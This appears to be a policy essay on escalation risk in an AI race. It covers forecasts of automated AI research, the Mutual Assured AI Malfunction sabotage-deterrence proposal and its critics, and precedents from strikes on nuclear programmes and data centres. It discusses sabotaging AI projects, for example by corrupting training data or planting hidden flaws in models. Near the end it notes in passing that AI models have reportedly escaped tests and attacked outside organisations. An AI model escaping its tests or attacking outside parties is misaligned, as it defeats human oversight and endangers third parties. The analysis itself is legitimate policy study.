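President Kennedy learned of the missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962, and Khrushchev agreed to remove them on 28 October. On the first day, Kennedy and many of his advisers leaned towards an air strike. The Soviets did not know that the Americans had found the missiles, so Kennedy's group could argue in secret for almost a week. By then he had chosen a blockade, which gave Khrushchev a chance to back down. Kennedy said that December that he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had had to act within the first 24 hours.

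The four weeks in the example are about twice as long as the Cuban crisis. But Kennedy had photographs of the missile sites, and further flights let analysts follow the construction. An AI crisis might last longer and still leave the leader less sure of the basic facts. In the Cuban crisis, more time also gave accidents more chances to happen. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without Moscow's approval, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace.

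Warning of a nuclear attack leaves far less time. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. Once officers have assessed the warning, a president might have less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch land-based missiles before the attack destroys them. Nobody can work out a new option in that time, so the president has to choose from existing plans.

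False alarms have happened under these conditions. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on American warning displays as a large Soviet attack. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations and found within minutes that nothing was coming. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more.

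A government worried about a rival's AI would have more time but might have no equivalent of the radar check. It can still reduce the pressure to act on a warning, much as nuclear powers did by building forces that could survive an attack. Frelinger and Mueller recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whether or not it wins the race. A government that expects to withstand a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack before it happens.

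Research suggests that time pressure narrows what people consider. In *The 1914 Case* (1965), the political scientist Ole Holsti studied the messages of European leaders before the First World War. As tension rose, the leaders became more concerned about time and saw fewer choices for their own countries than for their enemies. Existing plans also limited them. On 1 August, the German emperor wanted to send his whole army against Russia and leave France alone. His chief of staff told him this was impossible because the army's detailed plan called for an attack in the west.

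Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1988) found a similar narrowing in experiments where people had to choose quickly between gambles. They first worked faster, then looked at less of the information, and under severe time pressure used simpler rules. Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2013) found that time pressure made people more cautious about gambles with only losses but did not change their attitude to risk in gambles with only gains. These subjects had seconds to decide and little at stake. A head of government would have advisers and more time, and might see either attacking or waiting as the more cautious choice.

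### How fast automated research might move

Many forecasters expect AI to take over AI research within a few years. In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Clark gave a 60% or higher chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues note that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months until 2024 and has doubled about every three months since. If the faster trend continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to do research projects that take people months.

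These dates can move by much more than a month. The AI Futures Project forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had the automated coder, an automated AI researcher and superintelligence all arriving within months of one another in 2027. That December, the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had.

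Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again. Forecasts may become more precise as the milestone approaches, and a spy inside a laboratory could know more than outside forecasters. But the experts' recent record gives little reason to trust a 12-week forecast to be accurate to within a month.

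Even a leader who knew the date of full automation wouldn't know how quickly the rival would pull ahead afterwards. With Chan and colleagues' average values, software would become about 1.5 times as good in the first 12 weeks after full automation, and about 12 times as good in the last 12 weeks of the 17-month acceleration described earlier. A leader who treated full automation as her deadline would be acting well over a year before software was improving ten times as fast as today. If she waited until the acceleration was obvious, the rival would gain far more during a 12-week delay.

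That calculation ignores shortages of data and computing power. Chan and colleagues also warn that such models may not hold for an enormous digital workforce, because some problems have to be solved in sequence. Training a frontier model can also take three months or more, so a rival 12 weeks from the threshold might be a single training run away from it. If that run failed, the rival could reach the threshold months later than expected. Companies can avoid part of this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how far that can go.

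### How long new weapons would take

A rival that automates AI research does not immediately have new weapons. As Fearon points out, people would still have to build them and train forces to use them. Mueller, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, assumes that major economies and militaries will need more than a few years after AGI arrives to integrate it widely.

Even an urgent weapons programme can take years. The US Navy began the Polaris missile programme in 1956, and the first submarine armed with the missiles went on patrol in November 1960. Suppose one of those four years went on design and the other three on building, testing and training. If AI made design ten times faster and changed nothing else, the programme would still take 3.1 years. If AI also doubled the speed of everything else, it would take 1.6 years.

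Cyberattacks could come sooner. Chan and colleagues think that cyber defence might keep pace with attack because AI could speed up both, although slow organisations could hold defenders back. Biological weapons are more worrying because, even if AI helps design both viruses and vaccines, a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each recipient.

These delays weaken the idea that a leader has only 12 weeks before her country is defenceless. However, she may have less time to stop the rival than to prepare for what it builds. Once the rival's AI can find and repair weaknesses in the rival's networks, sabotage may stop working, even if the new weapons are years away. The delay gives her little reason to hold back now unless she believes her country can adapt and use those years to strengthen its defences.

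### Whether speed or ambiguity is more dangerous

Two contributors to Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether reaching AGI sooner would make conflict more or less likely. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when governments are unsure of one another's capabilities and intentions. A government may then mistake a rival's defensive measures for preparations to attack, respond in kind, and eventually decide that striking soon is safer than falling behind. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union's deep uncertainty about each other contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

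Kreps argues that a quick and reasonably open transition would shorten this period. Governments could follow one another's progress through published test results, disclosures about models and the amount of computing power in use. AGI might help leaders predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade. She accepts that AI could also reinforce mistaken assumptions, and that a state that revealed its progress could fall behind one that kept its work secret.

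Miles Brundage thinks the pace is itself a danger. He argues that competition is already making companies cut corners on safety. He says outside testers now often get days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. Nuclear deterrence became fairly stable only after years of work on strategy, diplomacy and communication between militaries, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated military systems react to each other and escalate before people understand what is happening. A hotline between leaders could be too slow to stop it.

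Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027, AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The acceleration METR measured at Anthropic makes a long wait look less likely, but it doesn't show which kind of transition would be safer.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how either could be right. Suppose there is one serious false alarm a year. In a slow transition lasting ten years, governments have time to investigate, and each alarm carries a 5% risk of war. In a fast one lasting two years, they have to hurry, and each alarm carries a 30% risk. The total risk of war is about 40% in the slow transition and 51% in the fast one. If hurrying raised the risk per alarm to only 20%, the fast transition would be slightly safer, at 36%.

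Transparency helps at either speed. If it halved false alarms, the original risks would fall to 23% for the slow transition and 30% for the fast one. This supports Kreps's case for transparency more than her case for speed. But the volume's editors point out that competitive pressure might make transparency less likely.

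## Threatening sabotage to deter a rival's AI project

A leader with only weeks to respond to a rival's breakthrough would be safer if the rival had never attempted it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterring such attempts with the threat of sabotage, an approach they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

### What the proposal says

The argument is that a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states' survival whether or not the rival controlled it. The rival could use it to dominate them, or lose control of it and leave them in danger from the AI itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore predict that other states "will act to disable threatening AI projects" instead of waiting. Promises would not reassure these states. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that Russia would take no comfort from an American pledge to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

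Delaney separates the proposal's prediction from its recommendation. The prediction is that states will behave this way whether or not anyone advises it. The recommendation is that governments should accept the arrangement and make it more stable, because it is the safest realistic route to superintelligence. The prediction relies on how vulnerable AI projects are to sabotage today. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for AI chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. They add that cyber commands routinely prepare attacks against foreign AI projects, so sabotage would not require a new doctrine.

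The response to a threatening project would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run. Open cyberattacks would come next, then physical attacks on data centres and their power supply, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating in steps gives the rival chances to back down.

To keep threats and sabotage from escalating, governments would hold talks, introduce inspections and avoid protecting their own AI projects too heavily, because a project that nobody can stop looks like a bid for dominance. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war.

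### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering an attack. Under MAD, states threaten to retaliate if nuclear weapons are used against them. A country can therefore own thousands of warheads without provoking a strike, and a rival whose arsenal would survive an attack can wait until one has happened before responding. Under MAIM, a state threatens to attack a rival for developing superintelligence. It has to attack first, based on its judgement of what the rival will soon be able to do, because responding after the rival has finished might be too late.

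Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference. They describe MAIM as preemption, though by the usual definitions it is closer to prevention, and they compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is that the United States and China, unlike Iran, both have nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

Missile submarines make a nuclear balance more stable because an enemy can't find them, but under MAIM, stability depends on AI projects that an enemy can find and damage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that this inverts the logic that kept the Cold War peace, which was that neither side could gain by striking first. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, which he had written with two RAND colleagues (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), made a similar case.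 It warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each government watching the other for the moment to attack. It also pointed out that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone attacked might be able to block the attack. The threat would then no longer work, and a government that expected this would have a reason to act early on poor evidence.

In one respect, though, MAIM may be less dangerous than a contest between vulnerable nuclear forces. A defender of the proposal, commenting under an article by Wildeford and Delaney, points out that sabotaging a rival's AI project doesn't generally stop the rival from sabotaging yours, because its hackers and missiles would survive the loss of a data centre. A state therefore can't protect its own project by attacking first, which removes one motive for a preemptive attack. It still has a preventive motive to stop the rival's project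 before it succeeds.

The article itself makes the most detailed comparison with MAD. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence reliable:

- an obvious trigger for retaliation
- an attack that the victim can see coming
- an attacker that the victim can identify
- forces that survive the attack
- retaliation that almost certainly succeeds
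- weapons that do not escape human control
- an understanding of all this on both sides

They judge that MAIM lacks most of these and that the rest are doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some of the items are irrelevant because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A state can lose its AI project to sabotage without having attacked anyone or knowing who did it, and the prospect of that loss may be enough to deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja also ask less of MAIM than of MAD, since it only has to hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

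This is a fair answer on surviving forces, but it only partly addresses how to identify the attacker. It does not settle whether states would recognise the trigger, whether sabotage would work, or whether both governments would understand the rules.

### What it would take to make a rival stop

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests the proposal against standard conditions for deterrence. The rival must know what will trigger an attack, and must believe that the attack would work and that the other state would accept the consequences of launching it. The threatened loss must also outweigh what the rival hopes to gain by continuing.

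The last condition depends on the kind of loss threatened. Deterrence by denial means persuading a state that its project will fail, while deterrence by punishment means threatening further harm, so that the state would regret trying even if the project succeeded. Attacks on the AI project alone are denial, but the final steps of MAIM are punishment because they reach targets unrelated to AI.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state values building superintelligence at 10, compared with a world where nobody builds it. If sabotage stops the project, the state loses 1 in wasted investment, or 10 if the attacker also damages its wider economy. The table shows the minimum chance of survival at which the project is worth pursuing.

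| What the state expects if it holds back | Sabotage hits only the project | Attack also hits the economy |
|---|---|---|
| A share in the benefits of a joint slowdown, worth 2 | 27% | 60% |
| No gain or loss | 9% | 50% |
| The rival builds superintelligence anyway, which costs it 5 | 6% | 40% |

In the last row, the state suffers the loss of 5 whether it holds back or tries and fails.

If a rival neither gains nor loses by holding back, a threat to sabotage its project, with no further punishment, deters it only if the sabotage would work more than 91% of the time. Rehman and colleagues likewise argue, without numbers, that a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a rival, and expects that a MAIM threat strong enough to deter would have to include punishment and would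 carry a much higher risk of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money and effort on protection, which would slow it down. It might avoid the methods its opponents had named as most threatening, such as fully automated research. If it ignored every warning, other governments could justify stronger action. They doubt that a state expecting such a response would continue regardless.

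The objection still applies to threats that target only the AI project. The reply gives good reasons to expect some delay, but "stronger action" against a rival that persists would again rely on punishment and carry the risk of war that concerns the critics.

### Red lines

Hendrycks expects fully automated AI research, the trigger he favours, to take months and to be visible enough for rivals to disrupt.

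Wildeford and Delaney object that a state could approach this line by "salami slicing", advancing in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Anthropic's index of the share of its research that Claude leads illustrates the difficulty. The share rose steeply during 2026, but the index doesn't define a level at which a foreign government would be justified in sabotaging the company.

MIRI adds that AI capabilities tend to improve together. A model trained to write better software will probably be better at AI research too, so a red line based on research ability would also cover ordinary commercial products. Developers can extend a model's abilities after training by giving it better tools, so even someone who tested the finished model could underestimate it. And if the red line is full automation, a developer that crosses it may gain a decisive advantage soon afterward.

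Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines can work without being exact, just as laws that require people to act "reasonably" affect behavior without defining the word. Delaney argues similarly that nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that nothing would happen. Under MAIM, governments could also clarify their limits through regular talks. If the talks failed, a government could use a minor act of sabotage to warn its rival that it had gone too far.

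Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put months or years between full automation and superintelligence. The averages from Chan and colleagues are broadly consistent with this, but they are uncertain. A government could also lose much of that time to detection and assessment.

Red lines therefore don't have to be precise, but the salami-slicing problem remains: a rival can advance in steps too small to provoke a response. A state that stops just short of automating AI research has already built most of what it needs to go further, whereas a state that decides not to attack a power grid is no closer to destroying it a year later.

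For sabotage to work as a warning, the victim also has to know that someone attacked it, who did it and why. A company might take a damaged training run for a software fault or blame the wrong country. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI because it can't otherwise compete, and Washington could easily mistake a Russian operation for a Chinese one. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the *risk* of sabotage can deter without attribution, but their system of escalating warnings requires attribution.

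### Whether anyone would believe the threat

According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think that much less would be enough while security is poor, and that a state in a race would not have time to fix the weaknesses. Delaney suggests that an attacker might not have to destroy anything. If China inserted a hidden flaw into an American model, or merely claimed to have, the American armed forces might not dare to use the model.

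The defender of MAIM who commented under Wildeford and Delaney's article concedes that uncertainty about whether sabotage would work makes MAIM less stable than MAD, but considers this a problem for the future, when projects are better protected. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if frontier projects became highly resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, which they call dangerously unstable. Better security would thus remove the milder steps that are supposed to make MAIM safe.

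A state able to sabotage a rival's AI project may still hold back for fear of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, in which the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use such American warnings as evidence that vague threats can deter. But if the warnings deter cyberattacks, they may also deter the ones that MAIM requires. Tampering with a training run would probably fall well below the threshold for a nuclear response, but because that threshold is vague, Beijing couldn't be sure.

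The earlier bargaining example points to the same weakness. In that example, a strike that delayed the rival by only three years was not worth a war, so a rival that had done the same calculation would treat the threat of a strike as a bluff. A threat of covert sabotage is easier to believe, but it would deter less because sabotage would cause a shorter delay.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials learn what is at stake. They note that few people in 1930 would have taken MAD seriously, and that governments may come to see a bid for superintelligence as an act of war. Delaney adds that a state can show its resolve by escalating gradually from small attacks to larger ones. This could matter for China, which has issued many "final warnings" on other subjects without following through.

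Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba. They think a state would be most likely to take a similar risk over AI if its rival were clearly in the middle of an intelligence explosion. If they are right, the threat of physical attack would be most believable when little time was left to act on it.

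The target could also make threats. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any sabotage, strengthens its data centres and conceals its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. Nothing in MAIM prevents a state from doing this, and the commenter who defends MAIM accepts that a state could do so and that it would be destabilising.

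### Whether restraint would be rewarded

A deterrent threat includes a promise to leave a state alone if it stops. In the table, with a reward of 2 for holding back, a state needs a 27% chance of success to justify racing, up from 9%, even though the threat is no stronger. If the state expects its rival to go ahead regardless, the required chance falls to 6%.

Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while expanding its own. But a Chinese government that feared superintelligence enough to take such risks might also agree to limit its own research, which would make a joint slowdown easier for Washington to accept. An American president might be accused of giving in to blackmail even over a good agreement. Delaney suggests the American government could avoid this by presenting the slowdown as a response to its own safety concerns.

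Each side would also need to check that the other had slowed down. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, since a state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A state could instead threaten a target it can already see, such as a harmless AI project or something unrelated to AI, but other states would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

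Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states could adopt MAIM gradually. States would start with what their spies can find out, and the resulting tension would give them a reason to accept verification they would otherwise refuse. This works only if early intelligence is good enough to make the threat of sabotage meaningful, which Arnold doubted in AI Frontiers. Arnold's doubt is the strongest objection to the claim that MAIM can begin safely before any inspections exist.

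### How likely it is to work

Delaney has estimated the probability of the prediction, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He thinks there is a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to be ruinous. If it did, he puts the chance at about 60% that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happened, he thinks there is about a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that all of this would happen.

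The same figures imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China carries out damaging attacks and the United States does not back down. This includes the outcomes the critics fear most, though it would not always mean war, since American companies might carry on in better-protected facilities.

These are one analyst's judgements. Raising each by ten percentage points changes the overall estimate to 39%, and lowering each by ten changes it to 15%. The estimate may also understate the chance of success, because the threat alone might persuade the United States not to race. China would then never need to attack, so Delaney's second condition would not be met even though deterrence had worked.

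### Revisions and official attitudes

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can observe these more easily than research, and states would have more time to respond. Members of the institute have since moved from deterrence towards a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes halting dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available. An earlier line answers much of the salami-slicing objection, but states would have to give up more of the benefits of AI, and sooner, so they would want more in return.

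MAIM's critics at RAND, including Frelinger, Mueller and Mazarr, want AI infrastructure that can survive sabotage, which contradicts MAIM's advice to leave projects exposed. Delaney explains why reasonable people might disagree. Someone who thinks AI will be uncontrollable without a long delay might accept some risk of war to get one, while someone more afraid of nuclear war would prioritize avoiding escalation. He recommends research on verification in either case.

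Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have adopted MAIM. Mazarr writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition with no approaching moment of defeat. He thinks this could change if one clear threshold appeared on the way to superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang may be right that AI projects are open to sabotage, but no government has made the threat, so it can't yet deter a rival.

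## Cyber, kinetic and nuclear escalation against AI projects

No government is known to have attacked a frontier AI project to slow it down. But states have attacked each other's nuclear programmes, power grids and, in 2026, commercial data centres. These cases give some idea of what an attack on an AI project could achieve. The table lists five forms of attack in order of severity, with rough judgements about each.

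| Form of attack | What it could destroy | Likely delay | Can the victim identify the attacker? | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | A training run, or trust in the finished model | Weeks to months | Often not | Tighter security, similar sabotage |
| Open cyberattack | Data, software, access to computers | Days to months | Usually, but perhaps too late | Cyberattacks, sanctions |
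| Attack on power or chip supply | Transformers, substations, chip plants | Hours to years | Depends on the method | Attacks on infrastructure, possibly war |
| Strikes on data centres | Buildings and chips | Months to years | Almost certainly | Missile strikes, probably war |
| Nuclear threat | Nothing, unless carried out | Unknown | Yes | Nuclear alert, counter-threats |

### Sabotage, cyberattack and power cuts

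A saboteur could corrupt a model's training data or alter the code so the model learns badly. Companies save copies of a model during training, so engineers who notice the fault after a week can return to an earlier copy and lose little more than that week. If they notice only after a three-month run ends, they may lose all three months. One person with access can disrupt training. In 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project, though it said its commercial models were unaffected.

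The best-known case of state sabotage is Stuxnet, malware that journalists traced to the United States and Israel. It made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. Iran appears to have replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. Obama administration officials estimated that Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years, but other experts doubted this because enrichment soon recovered. Iran did not go to war over the sabotage. American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over cyberattacks on American banks, and many analysts consider those attacks partly a reply to Stuxnet.

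An open cyberattack could do more damage at once, but it is harder to contain. In June 2017, Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with malware called NotPetya, which spread to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion of damage. The shipping company Maersk spent ten days reinstalling 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. The American and British governments didn't publicly blame Russia until almost eight months after the attack, though the FBI took less than four weeks to blame North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. Governments may privately reach a conclusion sooner, but in a crisis lasting 12 weeks, a leader might have to respond before being sure who had attacked.

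Power supplies are another target. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) ranks power disruption among the most acute threats to AI data centres, along with physical attack and cyberattack. Short interruptions are easier to cause than long ones. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by operating switches manually. In April 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a Californian substation. Repairs took 27 days, but the utility avoided a major blackout by rerouting power. The authorities have never publicly identified the gunmen, so an attacker who uses rifles rather than missiles can remain anonymous.

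### How long attacks delayed nuclear programmes

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that Israel believed would produce plutonium for bombs. Using Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also led it to start a secret weapons programme. Ten years later, despite much inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The programme included the electromagnetic separation that American analysts missed before the 1991 Gulf War.

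Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, when war and inspections ended its programme, and defenders of the attack can cite this. But the attack had also made the programme larger and harder to see, and without that war Iraq might have built one.

Israel's destruction of the Syrian reactor in September 2007 worked better. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, cleared the site and did not retaliate. Israel did not officially acknowledge the strike until 2018, which made it easier for President Assad to do nothing. There is no public evidence that Syria built another reactor. Its nuclear program had depended on North Korean help and a single main site, and four years later the country was in a civil war.

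Iran had far more knowledge and equipment than Syria. Israel began attacking its nuclear programme on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three sites on 22 June. A few days before the American strikes, *U.S. Involvement in Israel's Attack on Iran* (Kimball, Davenport and Countryman, 2025) warned that such strikes would increase the risk of proliferation and set back efforts to reach an agreement. A leaked preliminary American assessment put the delay to the programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. The United States and Israel were bombing Iran again eight months after the American strikes.

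In the earlier bargaining example, a three-year delay was never enough to justify a war. Even the generous official estimates of the delays caused by Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes are shorter than three years. Only in Syria does an attack appear to have ended a programme, but neither the United States nor China depends on a single AI site, or on foreign experts the way Syria depended on North Korea.

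Even a delay of months could matter in a close race. If Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, sabotage that delayed American companies by seven months would let China catch up. This assumes that Chinese companies would keep progressing at the same pace. They might not, because some of their progress comes from training on the outputs of American models.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

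Iran struck data centres in the Gulf on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began that year's bombing campaign. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, said that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026). Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that the attacks damaged buildings and interrupted power, and that water from the fire suppression systems caused more damage.

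Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reports that a damaged site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline more than six months after the Iranian strikes. By then, AWS had concluded that it could not restore data held only in one of its three Emirati zones, as Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. In July, Iranian state-linked media claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

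Iranian state television linked the March attack to the data centres' support for enemy military and intelligence activities. As Just Security noted that month, no public information showed whether the attack had affected American military operations. The Intercept (2026) reports that a semi-official Iranian news agency listed dozens more technology sites as suitable targets, including data centres owned by Microsoft and Google.

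Iran attacked data centres in the war, and analysts cited by The Washington Times (2026) say that the United States did too. The article describes a strike on a centre that processed bank payments to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Guards reportedly threatened the planned Stargate AI data centre in the Emirates if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid.

Data centres have therefore become targets in war, but the known attacks were aimed at an enemy's armed forces, finances and infrastructure, not its AI research. The AWS sites were ordinary cloud facilities. AI data centres tend to be much larger, which makes them easier to hit, and each gigawatt of capacity costs at least $50 billion. Emirati officials have since suggested building data centres underground and placing drone defences near them. If other governments did the same, attacks on AI projects could push the work into places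 that are harder to watch and hit, as the bombing of Osirak did with Iraq's nuclear work.

### What a strike would do to an intelligence explosion

Chan and colleagues' growth formula gives a rough estimate of how much a strike could delay a rival that had already automated its research. The amount of digital research labour depends on the computing power available to run it, so if only a share s of that computing power survives, software improves at s^λ times its former rate. At their average value of λ = 1.40, losing a fifth of the computing power would stretch the 17-month acceleration described earlier to about 23 months, and losing half would stretch it to about 45. The delays would be shorter if λ is lower, as it may well be, or if the rival replaced the destroyed chips.

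The rival could also move computing power from customers to research. Suppose it uses half its capacity for research and half to serve customers, and a strike destroys half of the total. If it stops serving customers, its researchers have as much computing power as before. The strike would then hurt the economy but delay the research only by the time needed to move the work.

Destroying the hardware does not destroy the model. AWS customers who had stored copies elsewhere could resume their work in other regions, and an AI company can just as easily keep its model weights in several places. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk drive. A hidden copy would be harder for inspectors to find than Iran's missing uranium, because it would leave no trace until someone ran it on a large number of chips.

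An attack could also convince a sceptical government that AGI is important. If American missiles hit Chinese data centres, Chinese leaders who had been content to deploy existing AI widely would learn that the US government considered AGI worth a war, and might start the crash programme the attack was supposed to prevent.

### CNAS and the Chinese response

Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, wrote CNAS's August report, *Superpowers and AGI*. Newspapers and technology sites reported it as a call to prepare military strikes on Chinese data centres, but CNAS's own summary does not mention strikes. It recommends a scenario exercise to work out when and how Washington might try to block a Chinese AGI project. The summary also recommends being ready to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, and opening diplomatic channels with China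 on AI.

Passages quoted in the press go further. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes on how a lagging state could sabotage the leader's AGI through physical infiltration or cyberattack, which "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him calling missile and bomb attacks the final option and "the most dangerous". Both articles claim that he treats AGI as inevitable, but CNAS states that it makes no judgement about whether or when AGI will arrive.

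Stokes thus appears to want the American government to study strikes as a last resort, but does not appear to recommend one. Chinese media mostly did not make this distinction. Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, a commentary in a Communist Party-affiliated newspaper, called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It cited Stokes's White House career and CNAS's ties to the government as signs that such ideas could become official policy. 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), a report from a Shanghai news outlet, presented an AI researcher's reaction under a headline attributing the idea to American anxiety.

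*“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心*, a commentary on the Chinese-language site 华侨网 (2026), accepted that a think tank does not make American policy, but argued that openly discussing military strikes on Chinese data centres poisons the atmosphere. It also cited William Hartung, an American arms analyst, who warned that such an attack could start a war between two nuclear powers.

These are media commentaries, and Chinese leaders may see the matter differently. But they illustrate how preparing for a crisis can make it more likely. An American exercise on stopping Chinese AGI could expose bad plans before anyone used them, but Beijing could still take it as preparation for an attack. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, an online discussion of the MAIM proposal, similarly worried that presenting sabotage as inevitable and desirable could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. TechRadar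 asks whether China would be equally justified in bombing American data centres. American companies are ahead on current estimates, so Beijing could use that argument before Washington could.

### From a cyber intrusion to a war

In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into American military computers. Some officials suspected Iraq, but investigators traced the break-ins to two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli who had helped them. During an AI crisis, officials who found an intruder in a leading laboratory's computers would probably suspect the rival. They would also have to consider that an AI might have acted on its own, since AI models from American companies have escaped from tests and attacked outside organisations, as TechRadar notes.

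A limited attack on an AI project could look like the start of a general war if the project shares data centres with the military. The Pentagon buys cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which also serve banks and hospitals. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that the same data centres carry military and civilian work, so a strike on one can disrupt civilian life widely. The greater danger in a crisis is that an attack meant only to stop a training run could also disable military communications or intelligence analysis, and the victim could conclude that the attacker was trying to blind its forces before a larger attack. Governments could reduce this risk by keeping nuclear command and early warning systems out of commercial data centres.

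Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* points out that most American and Chinese data centres will be on home soil, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. A state could avoid striking its rival's homeland by attacking facilities abroad, as Iran did in the Gulf. That would be less likely to start a nuclear war, but would leave most of the rival's computing power untouched.

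### Taiwan

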